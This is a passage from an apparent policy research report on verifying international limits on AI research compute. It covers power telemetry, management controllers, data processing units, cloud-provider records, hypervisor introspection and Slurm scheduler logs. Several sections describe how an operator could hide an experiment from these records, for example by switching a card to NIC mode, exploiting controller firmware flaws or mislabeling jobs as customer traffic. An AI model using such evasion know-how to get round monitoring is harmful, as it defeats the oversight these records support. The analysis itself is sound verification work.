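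Timing is an unreliable way to tell research inference from customer inference. Customer traffic rises and falls during the day while rollouts can keep chips busy all night, but many companies also sell overnight processing, and an operator could schedule research to follow the daily pattern of customer demand. The published experiments don't show whether telemetry and power draw can separate the two. Rahman and Tajdari included no research agents, evaluations or reinforcement learning in their workloads, and they list serving many users at once as another gap. Better sensors wouldn't help when a researcher and a customer send a model the same prompt.

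A classifier is therefore most useful for enforcing a ban on all training. Under a cap on research compute or a ban on a particular kind of research, it can only check part of a record made elsewhere. Suppose 64 chips are listed in the scheduler's log as answering customers for six hours, but a probe records repeated optimizer updates on all of them. The verifier would have strong evidence that the log was false, but would still need the code or the agents' messages to find out what the chips were training.

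## Logging from management controllers and data processing units

Many AI servers already contain two small computers that could keep power or network records outside the server's operating system, so a verifier who wants such records may not need to install new sensors. The management controller manages the server's hardware, and the data processing unit (DPU) handles its network traffic. Each has its own processor, memory and software, so an intruder who takes over the server's operating system and wipes its logs doesn't automatically gain control of either device.

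No one appears to have published a trial that uses a management controller or a data processing unit to verify AI workloads. Kimpson used dedicated current-sensing hardware supplied by Amodo, Gargiulo and Kulp used a current probe, and Rahman and Tajdari used the chips' counters and a smart plug. Estimates of what the two devices could contribute therefore rest on technical documents and experiments with other instruments.

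### What a management controller reads

The management controller starts as soon as the server has mains power, before the main processor runs any software, and it keeps running after the server shuts down. In *Lights Out*, a conference talk on the security of these devices, Moore (2026) describes it as a separate machine with its own storage, Linux system and user accounts. Reinstalling the server's operating system doesn't change any of these.

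SecurityWeek's *CISA, NSA Share Guidance on Hardening Baseboard Management Controllers* lists temperature, voltage, humidity and fan speed among the readings a baseboard management controller takes. Most controllers in AI servers also measure power draw, list the installed parts and their firmware versions, and log events such as restarts. The parts list could help a verifier count chips. If it includes serial numbers, the verifier can compare them with purchase records and notice when an accelerator moves to another server.

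Monitoring programs usually collect this information through Redfish, a standard interface. The program sends a request to a web address on the controller and gets back a short structured text with, for example, the current power draw. OpenBMC, the open-source controller software, supports Redfish, as do most commercial products. A program can ask for a value at any time or have the controller send reports at intervals. However, the controller's own software, rather than Redfish, determines how often the value is updated, typically every second or every few seconds.

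Readings at that rate could expose a false claim that a server was idle. The optimizer experiment occupies eight servers for six hours. If each server draws 8 kilowatts while training and 2 kilowatts while idle, the experiment uses 384 kilowatt-hours, compared with 96 if the servers had been idle. If the job scheduler's log listed all eight as idle, the controllers' readings would be four times what the log implied. The readings would not expose a log that falsely listed the job as answering customers, because that work can use just as much power.

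Telling training from inference would be harder. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the phases of a training step differ most clearly at frequencies below 200 hertz, and a sensor needs at least 400 samples a second to capture that whole range. Rahman and Tajdari told the two workloads apart with one reading a second, but they had nine counters for each chip, while a controller's main power reading combines eight accelerators with the processors, memory and fans.

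The controller can sometimes get readings for individual chips as well. Moore describes a management bus, a set of internal connections that links the controller to the power supplies, network card and accelerator board. Readings sent over this bus bypass the host's driver, but the operator's staff also administer the controller that receives them. Moore also found that nothing on the bus authenticates the parts connected to it, so a counterfeit part could return false data.

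### What passes through a data processing unit

A DPU takes over networking, storage and security work from the server's main processor, according to *In-Network Memory Access* (2025), a paper on such cards. Nvidia's version, called BlueField, contains Arm processor cores that run their own operating system. In the normal DPU mode that NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* describes, the card handles traffic as follows:

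1. When the server starts, the card blocks its network access until software on the Arm cores has loaded a set of rules.
2. The first packet of each new flow, meaning a series of packets between the same two programs, goes to a virtual switch on the Arm cores.
3. The virtual switch classifies the flow and can write a rule for the card's switching hardware.
4. The hardware then forwards the remaining packets without involving the Arm cores.

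For traffic that uses the card, this comes close to the "always invoked" property of a reference monitor, because the server can't communicate until the rules are in place. It also allows flows to be logged with little overhead, because the virtual switch has the addresses and start time, and the hardware can count the bytes.

Recording packet contents takes more resources, since the DPU would have to copy or hash packets that normally bypass its Arm cores. At 400 gigabits a second, a DPU carries about a petabyte in six hours. If the server encrypts its data before sending it, the DPU receives only the encrypted version. It could read the original if the operator had assigned the encryption to the DPU instead.

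Storage traffic may be the most useful part of the record. A DPU can make a remote disk look like a local one, so that every read and write passes through the card. Suppose the two models in the optimizer experiment have a billion weights each, and the agents save the full state of each run at four bytes per number. The AdamW run would save the weights and two running averages for each weight, or 12 gigabytes. An optimizer that kept only one average would save 8 gigabytes. An inspector could notice the difference, though an engineer could hide it by padding the file. The DPU could also hash the saved weights, which would help a verifier link successive jobs that continue the same training run. Like a hypervisor, however, it would handle numbered disk blocks and would need extra information to identify the files.

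The flow log has a similar gap. A DPU's record shows that two servers exchanged 50 gigabytes but not which job they were working on. *An End-to-End Assurance Framework for AI/ML Workloads in Datacenters* (2025) describes a system that matches network traffic to individual AI workloads by combining flow records from the switches with data from the GPUs and a log from a modified version of NCCL, the Nvidia library that accelerators use to exchange results. The NCCL log comes from software on the host, which the operator can alter.

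Some rules can be checked by measuring only the volume of traffic. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest limiting the bandwidth in and out of a group of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another and an outside connection that is fast enough for text but too slow for training. Text needs only a few bytes per token, whereas a model with a billion weights produces about 2 gigabytes of corrections to those weights per training step, at two bytes each. A DPU on every outside connection could report whether the group stayed below the limit. The limit would make it harder to join many groups into one large training run, but the optimizer experiment would fit inside a single group, and its outside traffic would stay far below the limit.

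### Traffic that bypasses the DPU

In servers with eight H100s, the accelerators exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between chips, so an experiment on one server can run without sending its intermediate results through any network card. Newer NVL72 systems connect 72 accelerators in a rack this way. The optimizer experiment needs 64, so both of its runs could take place within one such rack. Baker and colleagues consider these connections very difficult to tap.

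Larger jobs have to use a network, but it is often not the one the DPU serves. AI clusters commonly have a separate compute network, with its own cards, that accelerators use to exchange results during training. Nvidia sells a variant of BlueField for these networks, called a SuperNIC. The BlueField-3 version ships in NIC mode, in which the Arm cores are inactive and the card works as an ordinary network adapter. An operator could activate the cores, but Nvidia says NIC mode uses less power and improves network performance.

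Data read from a server's local disks also bypasses the DPU. If an operator copied a dataset to those disks on Monday and trained on it on Thursday, the DPU would record only Monday's transfer.

### Barring the host

In ordinary DPU mode, the card accepts configuration changes from its host server. Unless someone has locked the setting, an administrator on the server can switch the card to NIC mode from the command line. Once the card resets after the switch, any logging software on its Arm cores would no longer run.

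BlueField's Zero Trust mode, also called restricted mode, prevents this. The server's administrator can no longer install firmware on the card, take ownership of its network port, read its hardware counters, or use its tracing and direct management tools. NVIDIA's *mlxprivhost*, the manual for the command that sets these restrictions, describes them as a way to protect the card in environments where the host "cannot be considered 'trusted'".

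A data-center administrator keeps full control of the card through its Arm cores or a small management controller on the card, and can lift the restrictions from either with one command. The change requires a restart, so a verifier who received regular commitments from the card might notice an interruption. The verifier could also query the card's controller over Redfish for the current mode, but the operator administers the software that reports it.

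Cloud providers use these cards to keep control of servers they rent out, and the mode suits them because they are guarding against the customer on the host. It is much less useful to a verifier who is guarding against the company that runs the data center.

### Who controls the record

The table applies the five-point falsification test to an AI company that runs its own data center.

| Point | Management controller | Data processing unit |
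|---|---|---|
| Source | Technicians can replace a sensor or power supply | Network staff can send traffic over another route |
| Collecting software | Hardware staff install the firmware | Infrastructure staff install the Arm software and the switching rules |
| Path | The company's management network | The company's management network |
| Store | The company's log server | The company's log server |
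| Signing key | Routine readings usually have no signature, and an administrator can replace the controller's certificate | The administrator installs any key that signs the log |

Management controllers and data processing units are independent of the host but not of the operator, who normally holds their administrator passwords and updates their firmware. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on regulating AI through cloud companies, notes that these companies have physical and software control over their hardware. An AI company with its own data center has the same control.

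The management controller may not be fully independent of the host. Moore found that on some servers, including ones that run OpenBMC, an administrator of the host's operating system can create a controller account over an internal connection without logging in to the controller.

The records would still make cheating more laborious. To hide the optimizer experiment, the company would have to alter the scheduler's log, eight servers' power readings and any DPU records of storage traffic so that they agreed. That would take more people and leave more room for mistakes, which may be enough to deter a company that fears exposure. But a state could assign a team to write software that keeps the false records consistent.

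### A record of serious vulnerabilities

Management controllers have a poor security record. According to Moore, the US government warned in 2013 that the design of a protocol many controllers use was itself a problem, and controllers with the same weaknesses were still common on the internet in 2026. In June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency added a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC controller software to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited (CISA, 2025). Eclypsium, the security company that discovered the flaw, says in *A Historic First* that it was the first management-controller vulnerability in the catalog. SecurityWeek reports that AMI's controllers are in millions of devices, including some made by Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Nvidia. In April 2026, Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urged organizations to install an update for Cisco's controller "with the highest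 priority". According to Cisco, the flaw that the update fixes could let an outsider without a password gain administrator access.

A flaw that gives outsiders administrator access adds little to the power of an operator who already has it, but it lets the operator blame an altered log on a hacker. The verifier might be unable to prove otherwise.

Flaws matter more once the verifier has restricted the operator's control, since the operator could use them to regain it. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-18849* (2026), an entry in a Croatian government database, describes a flaw in IBM's version of OpenBMC. Under certain conditions, someone with an administrator account could use the firmware update process to run any code on the controller. An operator who kept such an account might therefore be able to install a false logger even if the verifier had to approve every official update.

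### What would make the records more trustworthy

These devices would be a better place to log if the verifier held the keys that approve firmware and sign the log. The operator could then read the records but not change the program that makes them. Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a device accept an update only if several named parties have approved it. Joint approval protects both sides, but it could delay urgent repairs such as the one for Cisco's controller, so the parties would need an emergency procedure.

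An operator has good reason to refuse a verifier full control of the existing management controller. A single login can give access to the server's keyboard, power switch, boot disk and firmware, so a rival state with the password could shut down or take over the data center. A read-only account would be a natural compromise, but it protects the operator only if the software enforces the limit. IBM's *This Power System update is being released to address CVE-2026-7868* warns that read-only users of some OpenBMC versions could make themselves administrators.

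Publishing the controller's source code would let both sides look for hidden functions. The build should also be reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the source gets exactly the same file. The verifier can then hash that file and compare the result with the hash the device attests to. Open code can still have serious flaws. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* found vulnerabilities in eight families of controllers, including the open-source OpenBMC. The device also needs to block a return to older firmware, because an old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature.

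Another option is to replace the device with one that both sides have vetted. Some newer servers have their management controller on a plug-in module, which Petrie and Aarne consider relatively easy to swap because the accelerators' performance depends little on it. They warn that its readings may be easier to fake, since the module is not on the main data path. They prefer to replace the network card, which data must pass through to reach other servers, and note that Amazon already puts its own cards in NVL72 systems. A replacement card might also read the accelerator's memory directly and hash the weights. But Nvidia's confidential computing blocked such access when they wrote, and an attacker might be able to falsify what the card reads.

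A trustworthy device would also need physical protection, because technicians could bypass it or feed it false signals. Petrie and Aarne suggest using seals and round-the-clock cameras, as in nuclear monitoring. Some older seals can apparently be defeated, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large fraction of a data center's accelerators without detection.

That reasoning works better for large training runs than for small experiments. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has 12,500 servers with eight GPUs each, and the optimizer experiment needs only eight servers. If the operator tampered with those eight and inspectors checked the seals on 100 servers chosen at random, the inspectors would have about a 6% chance of picking a tampered one. The operator could then reuse the same eight servers for hundreds of experiments without breaking another seal. Repeated inspections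 and cameras that record every opened case would raise the odds of finding them.

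## Logging at the hypervisor, and using the split between cloud provider and AI developer

An AI developer that rents its servers controls only part of the data center. The cloud provider runs the hypervisor, the management controllers, the network cards and the billing system, which all produce records the developer can't edit. A verifier could check the developer's account of its research against these records. The check's usefulness depends on what the provider can observe and whether the provider has a reason to help the developer cheat.

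### What a provider records about its customers

The hypervisor assigns accelerators to virtual machines. It follows instructions from the provider's control plane, the software that creates, changes and deletes virtual machines at a customer's request.

Suppose the company in the optimizer experiment rents its chips. Its staff ask the provider for eight virtual machines with eight H100s each, use them for six hours and delete them. The provider's control plane would log the customer's account, the machine type, the attached disks and networks, and the times of the request and deletion. The provider would also have measurements of network traffic and probably power draw.

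*Governing Through the Cloud* examined how far regulators could rely on such records. The table summarizes its findings, which draw on providers' privacy policies and interviews with six providers in late 2023 and early 2024.

| Record | Do providers already collect it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Type of hardware and hours of use | Yes | Hardly, if at all |
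| Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes | Only by changing the workload, probably at some cost in speed |
| Activity of each accelerator | Some do | Only by changing the workload, probably at some cost in speed |
| Code, data and training settings | No, by design | Does not arise |

The hardware and hours set an upper limit on how much a customer can compute. A customer that rents 5,000 H100s for 90 days can perform at most about 3.9 × 10^25 operations at the speed assumed earlier, or twice that in a less precise number format. The rental record would therefore be enough to show that the customer hadn't passed a limit of 10^26 operations on those chips, without anyone looking at its code.

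A rental record is less informative about small experiments. A developer with a long contract can leave its virtual machines running for months and start jobs with its own scheduler, so the control plane doesn't record when the optimizer test starts or ends. Even the bill may not distinguish busy chips from idle ones. Sean (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. The provider has to infer the activity of customers like this from power and traffic.

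### Reading a virtual machine's memory from outside

A provider could learn more through virtual machine introspection, which is already a commercial service. Google Cloud uses its hypervisor to scan customers' virtual machines for malicious software, without pausing the machines or installing anything inside them. It scans each machine's memory right after the machine is created and every 30 minutes after that, and it scans a copy of the disk at least daily.

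The scan collects the names of running programs, their processor use, hashes of memory pages and some information about the machine code. Google's software compares these with known signs of cryptocurrency mining. It also hashes parts of the operating system to detect tampering, and looks for programs that are waiting for processor time but don't appear in the program list. This last check targets the hiding technique that makes simple introspection tools unreliable.

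During the six-hour optimizer experiment, a similar service would scan each of the eight machines about a dozen times. It would probably find a Python program and the training library. Recognizing the research would be much harder. Mining programs circulate widely and contain fixed patterns that a provider can list, but an AI company's research code may have been written that morning and has no known hash. Google's description mentions only the virtual machine's memory and disks, not the accelerators' own memory, which holds the weights during training.

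Introspection would suit a rule that permits only approved software better than it would suit a ban on particular research. The verifier would supply hashes of the approved programs, and the provider would report anything else it found in memory. An agreement would have to make the scans compulsory, since Google's customers can turn them off.

### Servers without a hypervisor

Many AI clusters run on bare servers, which have no hypervisor to do the scanning. A developer that rents whole machines doesn't need a hypervisor to isolate it from other customers, because it doesn't share the machines with any. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, markets bare servers to customers who want to avoid the overhead of virtualization or need full access to the hardware.

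The provider can still keep control through separate equipment. AWS has moved most of the hypervisor's former work to its own cards in a design called Nitro, which AWS (2024) describes as the basis of every machine its main rental service has launched since the start of 2018. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* and AWS's *Passive communications design* explain how a command reaches a server:

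1. The control plane sends a command, such as "start this machine", to the Nitro Controller, a card with its own processor and firmware.
2. The Controller checks that the sender has permission and logs the request.
3. If the server has a hypervisor, the Controller passes the command on to it. On a bare server, the Controller acts through the management controller and a security chip on the main board.
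4. The control plane regularly asks the Controller for its logs and measurements. The Controller never starts a conversation itself, so an attempt to do so would be a sign of a fault or a break-in.

Other Nitro cards carry the server's traffic to the network and to remote and local disks, including the local reads that an ordinary data processing unit misses. The customer can't install different firmware because the security chip blocks the main processors from changing it.

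For the optimizer experiment on eight bare servers, the cards could supply start and stop times and the volume of network and disk traffic. They would have no list of programs and, like a data processing unit, would miss traffic between accelerators in the same server.

AWS has also given up some of its own access. According to AWS, no employee can log in to a Nitro server or read a customer's memory. Maintenance staff can use only a limited set of logged commands, none of which reaches customer data. As a result, engineers sometimes can't diagnose a fault on the machine where it occurs and have to reproduce it elsewhere with the customer's help. These claims come from AWS, which says that outside reviewers, including the security firm NCC Group, have validated the approach.

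Google's and Amazon's different choices show that introspection depends on the provider's policy as well as on having a hypervisor. If a regulator wanted AWS to inspect customers' programs, AWS would have to add the kind of access it advertises as impossible.

### Machines that hide their memory

Confidential computing rules out logging at the hypervisor. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) explains that a confidential virtual machine shields its code and data from the hypervisor and the host's operating system. Google's scanning service can't read these machines. A developer could choose this protection to keep its model weights from a provider that also competes with it, so a verifier couldn't treat the choice as suspicious.

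*RealmEye* restores introspection on one type of confidential machine, but for the machine's owner. The inspection program runs in trusted firmware that neither the hypervisor nor the virtual machine can alter, and it encrypts its results for the owner. It can also set its own scan times, because a dishonest provider that knew the schedule could help malicious software hide before a scan. The prototype found hidden programs on a simulated processor.

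In AI research verification, the developer under suspicion owns the machine, so the firmware would have to send its results to the verifier rather than to the owner. The developer would want strict limits on what those results contained.

The provider of a confidential machine still keeps all its quantitative records. It knows which customer has the chips and for how long, how much data enters and leaves, and how much power the server draws.

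### Four roles for a cloud provider

The proposal to turn these business records into a tool of AI regulation owes much to *Governing Through the Cloud*. It compares cloud providers to banks, which governments require to identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions. It gives providers four roles:

- As a securer, the provider protects models and data from theft.
- As a record keeper, it stores information about its customers and their use of its hardware.
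- As a verifier, it actively checks customers' identities and their claims about large workloads.
- As an enforcer, it restricts or cuts off a customer that breaks the rules.

A provider acting as verifier would ask a customer with a large cluster to declare its purpose. The provider would then run an automatic classifier on power and network readings, and investigate if the result didn't match the declaration. To protect trade secrets, it might tell the regulator only about cases with reasonable grounds for suspicion. *Governing Through the Cloud* considers it unacceptable for providers to read customers' code and data directly, so a provider could check whether a job was training a model but not whether it was testing an optimizer.

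US policy has since moved away from the scheme. Under Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, the government proposed that cloud companies identify foreign customers and report any that trained very large models. The White House rescinded the order in January 2025.

Rahman and Tajdari built their training classifier partly for cloud providers, which need one to catch a customer that splits a training run among several providers. Seferis and Fist argue that such splitting is detectable, but Rahman and Tajdari point out that the argument holds only if each provider can recognize training on its own chips. They also expect a provider to set a higher alarm threshold than a regulator would, to avoid accusing honest customers. A verifier that relied on providers would therefore want to set the threshold itself.

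Splitting a large run is also difficult because few companies have big enough clusters. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that each new generation of models has needed about ten times as much compute as the last. If the limit is just above the size of current models, a developer would have to spread the next one over more than ten providers. This obstacle doesn't apply to splitting small experiments to stay under a lower limit, because eight servers are easy to rent almost anywhere.

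### Who owns the data centers

The split between provider and developer exists only if they are different companies. Anthropic's IPO prospectus, made public in October 2026, describes its position in detail. The table adds what is known about other developers, with the date of the evidence because older entries may be out of date.

| Developer | Source of its compute | Evidence from |
|---|---|---|
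| Anthropic | Rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have all invested in it, and from SpaceX; has begun leasing data centers of its own | Late 2026 |
| Google, Amazon, Microsoft | Run their own data centers, use them for their own AI products and rent capacity to Anthropic | Late 2026 |
| SpaceX | Owns GPUs that it rents to Anthropic, and has an AI subsidiary | Late 2026 |
| OpenAI | Close partnership with Microsoft | 2024 |
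| Meta | Supplies most of its own | 2024 |
| ByteDance, Tencent | Large data-center companies themselves | 2024 |

None of the entries describes a developer that depends entirely on unconnected providers. The prospectus calls Anthropic's relationship with its three main suppliers "multifaceted and complex", according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. The suppliers sell Anthropic computing power, own part of the company, buy its models and compete with it.

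Anthropic also uses its own software to decide which workloads run on which provider's chips. Each provider can therefore record only its own share of the company's research, and a verifier needs records from all of them. Finding every provider takes some care, because Anthropic's prospectus doesn't name them all. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) used the filings of Anthropic's partners to identify one it doesn't name, the cloud company Akamai, to which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion.

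### An independent provider

The split is most useful if the provider owns no part of the developer and builds no rival models. Such a provider controls four of the five points in the test for falsification: the collecting software, the path, the store and the signing key. The developer can influence only the fifth, the source, by changing what its workloads do.

Suppose the developer tries to hide the optimizer experiment by leaving the eight servers out of the inventory it gives the verifier. The provider's rental record would expose the omission, because it lists eight more servers than the developer declared. If the developer instead declares all the servers but says that these eight were answering customers, the rental record would not expose the lie. To do that, the provider would need to classify the workload from power or accelerator readings.

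The provider's records are therefore good evidence of how much compute a developer had, but much weaker evidence of how the developer used it. They would be most useful for checking that a developer stays within a limit on total compute, or that a report such as Dean and Larsen's covers every chip.

Even an independent provider has a commercial interest in keeping its customer. SpaceX's contract with Anthropic brings in $1.25 billion a month for two clusters, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A provider that reported a customer of that size could lose the business to a competitor that monitors less closely. Holding every provider to the same reporting duty would reduce this pressure, as would sending the readings to the verifier automatically, so that no manager had to decide whether to accuse a customer.

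### A provider with a stake in the developer

Amazon has a larger interest in Anthropic's success. It had invested about $8 billion in the company by early 2026, and Fortune (2026) put the holding's paper value at roughly $74 billion. Anthropic has also promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over a decade.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that concealing forbidden research would raise the value of Amazon's holding by 5%, or $3.7 billion. If the chance of detection were 10%, Cankaya's inequality for deterrence implies that getting caught would have to cost Amazon more than $37 billion to deter it from helping. A fine that large would be extraordinary, although losing customers' trust might cost a cloud company more than any fine.

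But competition would give Amazon, Google and Microsoft a reason to report Anthropic if it cheated on a research limit. All three need compute for their own AI products, and a rival that cheated could overtake them. They might also have a reason to exaggerate a small discrepancy or use inspections to learn about a competitor's plans. The prospectus already warns that suppliers may "gain insight" into Anthropic's business. If the agreement bound all of these companies, they might instead prefer everyone's records to stay vague.

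Nobody can predict from the size of a shareholding which of these motives would be stronger. A verifier can reduce the risk by using several providers with different interests, and by asking for evidence that a provider can't easily distort, such as automatic readings with regular commitments. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends extra scrutiny and whistleblower protection in such cases and, in the longer term, rules that keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. It would make a provider's operating license or access to advanced chips depend on compliance. It also suggests using antitrust law to limit the partnerships that create the strongest incentives to collude.

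### One company that owns both

When Google trains a model in a Google data center, the same executives direct both the people who run the servers and the researchers. The cloud division's logs may still show that a research team broke the company's own rules, but they can't be an outside check on the company.

*Governing Through the Cloud* compares this arrangement to a corporation that runs its own bank. It argues that the reporting rules must cover a company's internal use of its chips, or a developer could avoid them by not classing itself as a customer. It also proposes direct inspections by the regulator. An inspector would have to treat the hypervisor and the control plane as the operator's own software, and would need some of the protections described earlier for chips and management controllers.

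Anthropic may be moving toward this arrangement. In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* reported that Anthropic was in early talks to lease up to one gigawatt of capacity as a direct tenant, to depend less on cloud providers. According to Forlini, the prospectus then announced a program called Anthropic Direct. Outside partners will secure the land and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic will pay them $125.2 billion in rent over five years.

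These partners would remain a second source of records, but possibly a much less informative one than a cloud provider. A company that manages a building knows how much electricity it supplies and who enters. The building's power meter would show a large training run but not the optimizer experiment, which would add about 48 kilowatts, or 0.005% of a gigawatt, to the load of eight otherwise idle servers.

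### Two companies under one government

This assumes the two companies can make their own decisions. In an agreement between rival states, the verifier may suspect their government directs both companies. Cankaya expects that neither side would trust commercial suppliers to resist their own government.

Existing laws make the concern reasonable. *Governing Through the Cloud* cites China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges companies to assist the intelligence services on request, and US surveillance orders that gave the government access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts in 2022. These powers make companies disclose information, and ordering them to falsify records for foreign inspectors would go further. But a government set on secretly breaking an international agreement would probably find a way to compel two companies to falsify records, or persuade them that national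 security required it.

A Chinese inspector would therefore get little reassurance from the fact that Amazon owns the servers and Anthropic rents them. An American inspector would have the same doubts about a Chinese developer and a Chinese provider. A provider from a third country would be a better witness if the suspected government could not reach its staff or records. However, states are unlikely to let a foreign company run the data centers they consider most sensitive.

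Confidential computing could give some protection against a government forcing a cloud provider to hand over a customer's data, because the provider can't read the data. That may make foreign developers more willing to accept a provider's monitoring, but it doesn't prevent the provider from issuing false records of the chips and hours used.

### What collusion would require

One reply to these objections is that a conspiracy between two companies is harder to keep secret than a decision inside one. The developer would have to alter its scheduler logs and accounts, and the provider would have to change its control-plane log, power readings, traffic measurements and bills to match. AWS says that it can trace every administrative action on its systems to a named person, with no shared logins. Someone who removed a record would therefore also have to remove the record of the removal, or rely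 on colleagues to ignore it.

Every additional participant is also a possible whistleblower. For illustration, if each person who knows of the deception has an independent 2% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one of *n* people does so is 1 − 0.98^*n*, which is about 18% for ten people and 55% for forty. A government could choose participants with security clearances and threaten them with prison, which would lower each person's chance of revealing the deception and make their decisions less independent.

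The reply is more convincing for large violations than for small ones. Hiding 10,000 chips for six months would involve purchasing, electricity, maintenance and accounting at both companies, but hiding the optimizer experiment may need no collusion, because the developer can label it as customer service.

More records also help only if someone compares them, and even records kept in good faith often disagree. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' filings for 2026 and found eighteen business relationships, only four of which were named on both sides. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same financial notes differed by $15.7 billion. Financial filings follow different rules from usage logs, and the discrepancies show no sign of wrongdoing, but they illustrate how far two large companies' accounts of the same relationship can diverge.

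An agreement could make the two companies' records easier to compare by fixing the definitions in advance. Both companies would list the same serial numbers, count hours in the same time zone and state whether a reserved but idle chip counts as used. Each day, each company would send the verifier a commitment to its own record before seeing the other's. If the records later disagreed, neither company could change its own to match without being detected. The companies could still agree on a false account before making their commitments, but they would have to do so every day, down to the individual machine.

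## Logging at the job scheduler

A job scheduler's log can show that two training runs occupied a developer's eight rented servers on a particular night, because a researcher or agent normally has to request accelerators from the scheduler before a run can start. The cloud provider's rental record can show that the developer had the servers for a month, but not what ran on them.

### How a job becomes a record

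Many research clusters use Slurm, an open-source scheduler maintained by the company SchedMD. A job is one request for computing resources, together with the program that will use them. Slurm handles a typical job as follows:

1. A researcher or an agent submits a script that states how many servers and GPUs the job needs, and for how long.
2. The controller, Slurm's central program, checks the submitter's permissions and limits and puts the job in a queue.
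3. When the job's turn comes and enough GPUs are free, the controller reserves particular servers and tells a small program on each one to start the work.
4. The controller sends the details to an accounting database when the job starts, and adds the end time and outcome when it finishes.

Kubernetes divides a job into pods. A pod is one or more containers (packages that hold a program and the software it needs) running together on one server. Some operators add a queueing program called Kueue. Kueue controls whether a job starts, and Kubernetes' own scheduler assigns its pods to servers (Zhang and Liao, *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, 2026). Kubernetes has no built-in accounting database like Slurm's, so the operator has to export job details to a separate store to keep a lasting record.

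### A record of the optimizer experiment

Suppose the agents submit their two training runs as two Slurm jobs that run at the same time, each on 32 GPUs in four servers. The table shows the main accounting fields with invented values. SchedMD's manual for *sacct*, the command that displays these records, defines the fields.

| Field | First job | Second job | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
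| Job number | 730214 | 730215 | Slurm |
| User | svc-agents-07 | svc-agents-07 | The login that submitted the job |
| Project (Slurm's "account") | pretrain-eff | pretrain-eff | The submitter, from a permitted list |
| Job name | opt-base | opt-new | The submitter |
| Command | sbatch train.sh adamw | sbatch train.sh cand3 | The submitter |
| Container | /images/train-41 | /images/train-41 | The submitter |
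| Resources | 4 servers, 32 GPUs | 4 servers, 32 GPUs | Slurm |
| Servers | gpu101 to gpu104 | gpu105 to gpu108 | Slurm |
| Start | 1 December, 22:00 | 1 December, 22:00 | Slurm |
| End | 2 December, 04:00 | 2 December, 04:00 | Slurm |
| State and exit code | Completed, 0 | Completed, 0 | Slurm, from how the program ended |

The scheduler is the lowest layer at which the experiment appears as a unit. The accelerators produce 64 separate sets of readings and the management controllers produce eight, but none of them show which sets belong together. The scheduler has to group the chips to start and stop them together, so its record also lists which chips share a job. A verifier needs that list to interpret alarms from a training classifier.

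Slurm doesn't track GPUs unless an administrator configures it to, according to SchedMD's *sacctmgr*, the manual for the command that manages the database. Storing the text of submitted scripts is also off by default. The fields identify servers but not individual GPUs, so a verifier would need an inventory to find the chips' serial numbers.

### Counting GPU-hours

Multiplying 32 GPUs by six hours gives 192 GPU-hours for each job, or 384 for the experiment's two jobs. Adding up these totals across a company would provide much of the workload database that Dean and Larsen propose.

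*It's All Training* (2026), a paper on training language models with synthetic data, reports a total of 16,044 GPU-hours for all the project's Slurm jobs. Generating text took 67% of those hours and training took 31%. Producing the final dataset took 38% of the total, and exploratory work took the rest. The project also used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to produce some training examples, but the project's scheduler did not count those calls because they ran on Google's chips.

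GPU-hours measure how long a job held its chips, not how much work the chips did. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) studied a Slurm cluster of 800 H100s in Japan while one project used it to develop medical language models. Jobs on 17 to 32 servers had a median GPU utilization of 98.4%, compared with 23.4% for jobs on one server. Some jobs hold GPUs without ever starting useful work. Zhang and Liao examined 40 million execution records from the Chinese company Alibaba and found that 52.7% of the executions never became ready to run, even though their assigned machines had enough GPUs.

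Counting reserved hours may still be fair for a cap on the share of compute, since other jobs can't use chips one job is holding. If the limit is on operations, an auditor also needs to know how fast the chips ran. *It's All Training* estimated that producing the dataset took about 4.4 × 10^21 operations, but it had to assume that the chips ran at 20% of their top speed.

### What published records reveal about the mix of work

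Scheduler records, or statistics based on them, are public for a few research clusters. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers Seren and Kalos, two clusters at Shanghai AI Laboratory, from March to August 2023. They had 4,704 A100 GPUs in total and ran about 684,000 GPU jobs. The table compares Seren and Kalos with the Japanese cluster, whose records date from early 2025.

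| Cluster | Kind of job | Share of jobs | Share of GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalos | Pretraining (the main training of a language model) | 3.2% | 94.0% |
| Kalos | Evaluation | 92.9% | 0.8% |
| Seren | Pretraining | 0.9% | 69.5% |
| SAKURAONE | 17 or more servers | 3.3% | 73.3% |
| SAKURAONE | 5 to 16 servers | 10.3% | 22.1% |
| SAKURAONE | 1 to 4 servers | 86.4% | 4.6% |

This imbalance helps an auditor checking compliance with a cap. Kalos ran about 20,000 GPU jobs, so examining the roughly 640 pretraining jobs would cover 94% of its GPU time. An inspector enforcing a ban on a kind of experiment would also have to consider the other 19,000 or so jobs. On the Japanese cluster, each of the two optimizer jobs would have belonged to the smallest size group, which contained most of the cluster's jobs but used very little of its time.

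The records can also show how a project develops. On the Japanese cluster, the largest jobs ran regularly from mid-January to early March, while medium-sized jobs became more common from mid-February. Konishi and colleagues interpret this as a shift from further pretraining to adapting the models for particular tasks.

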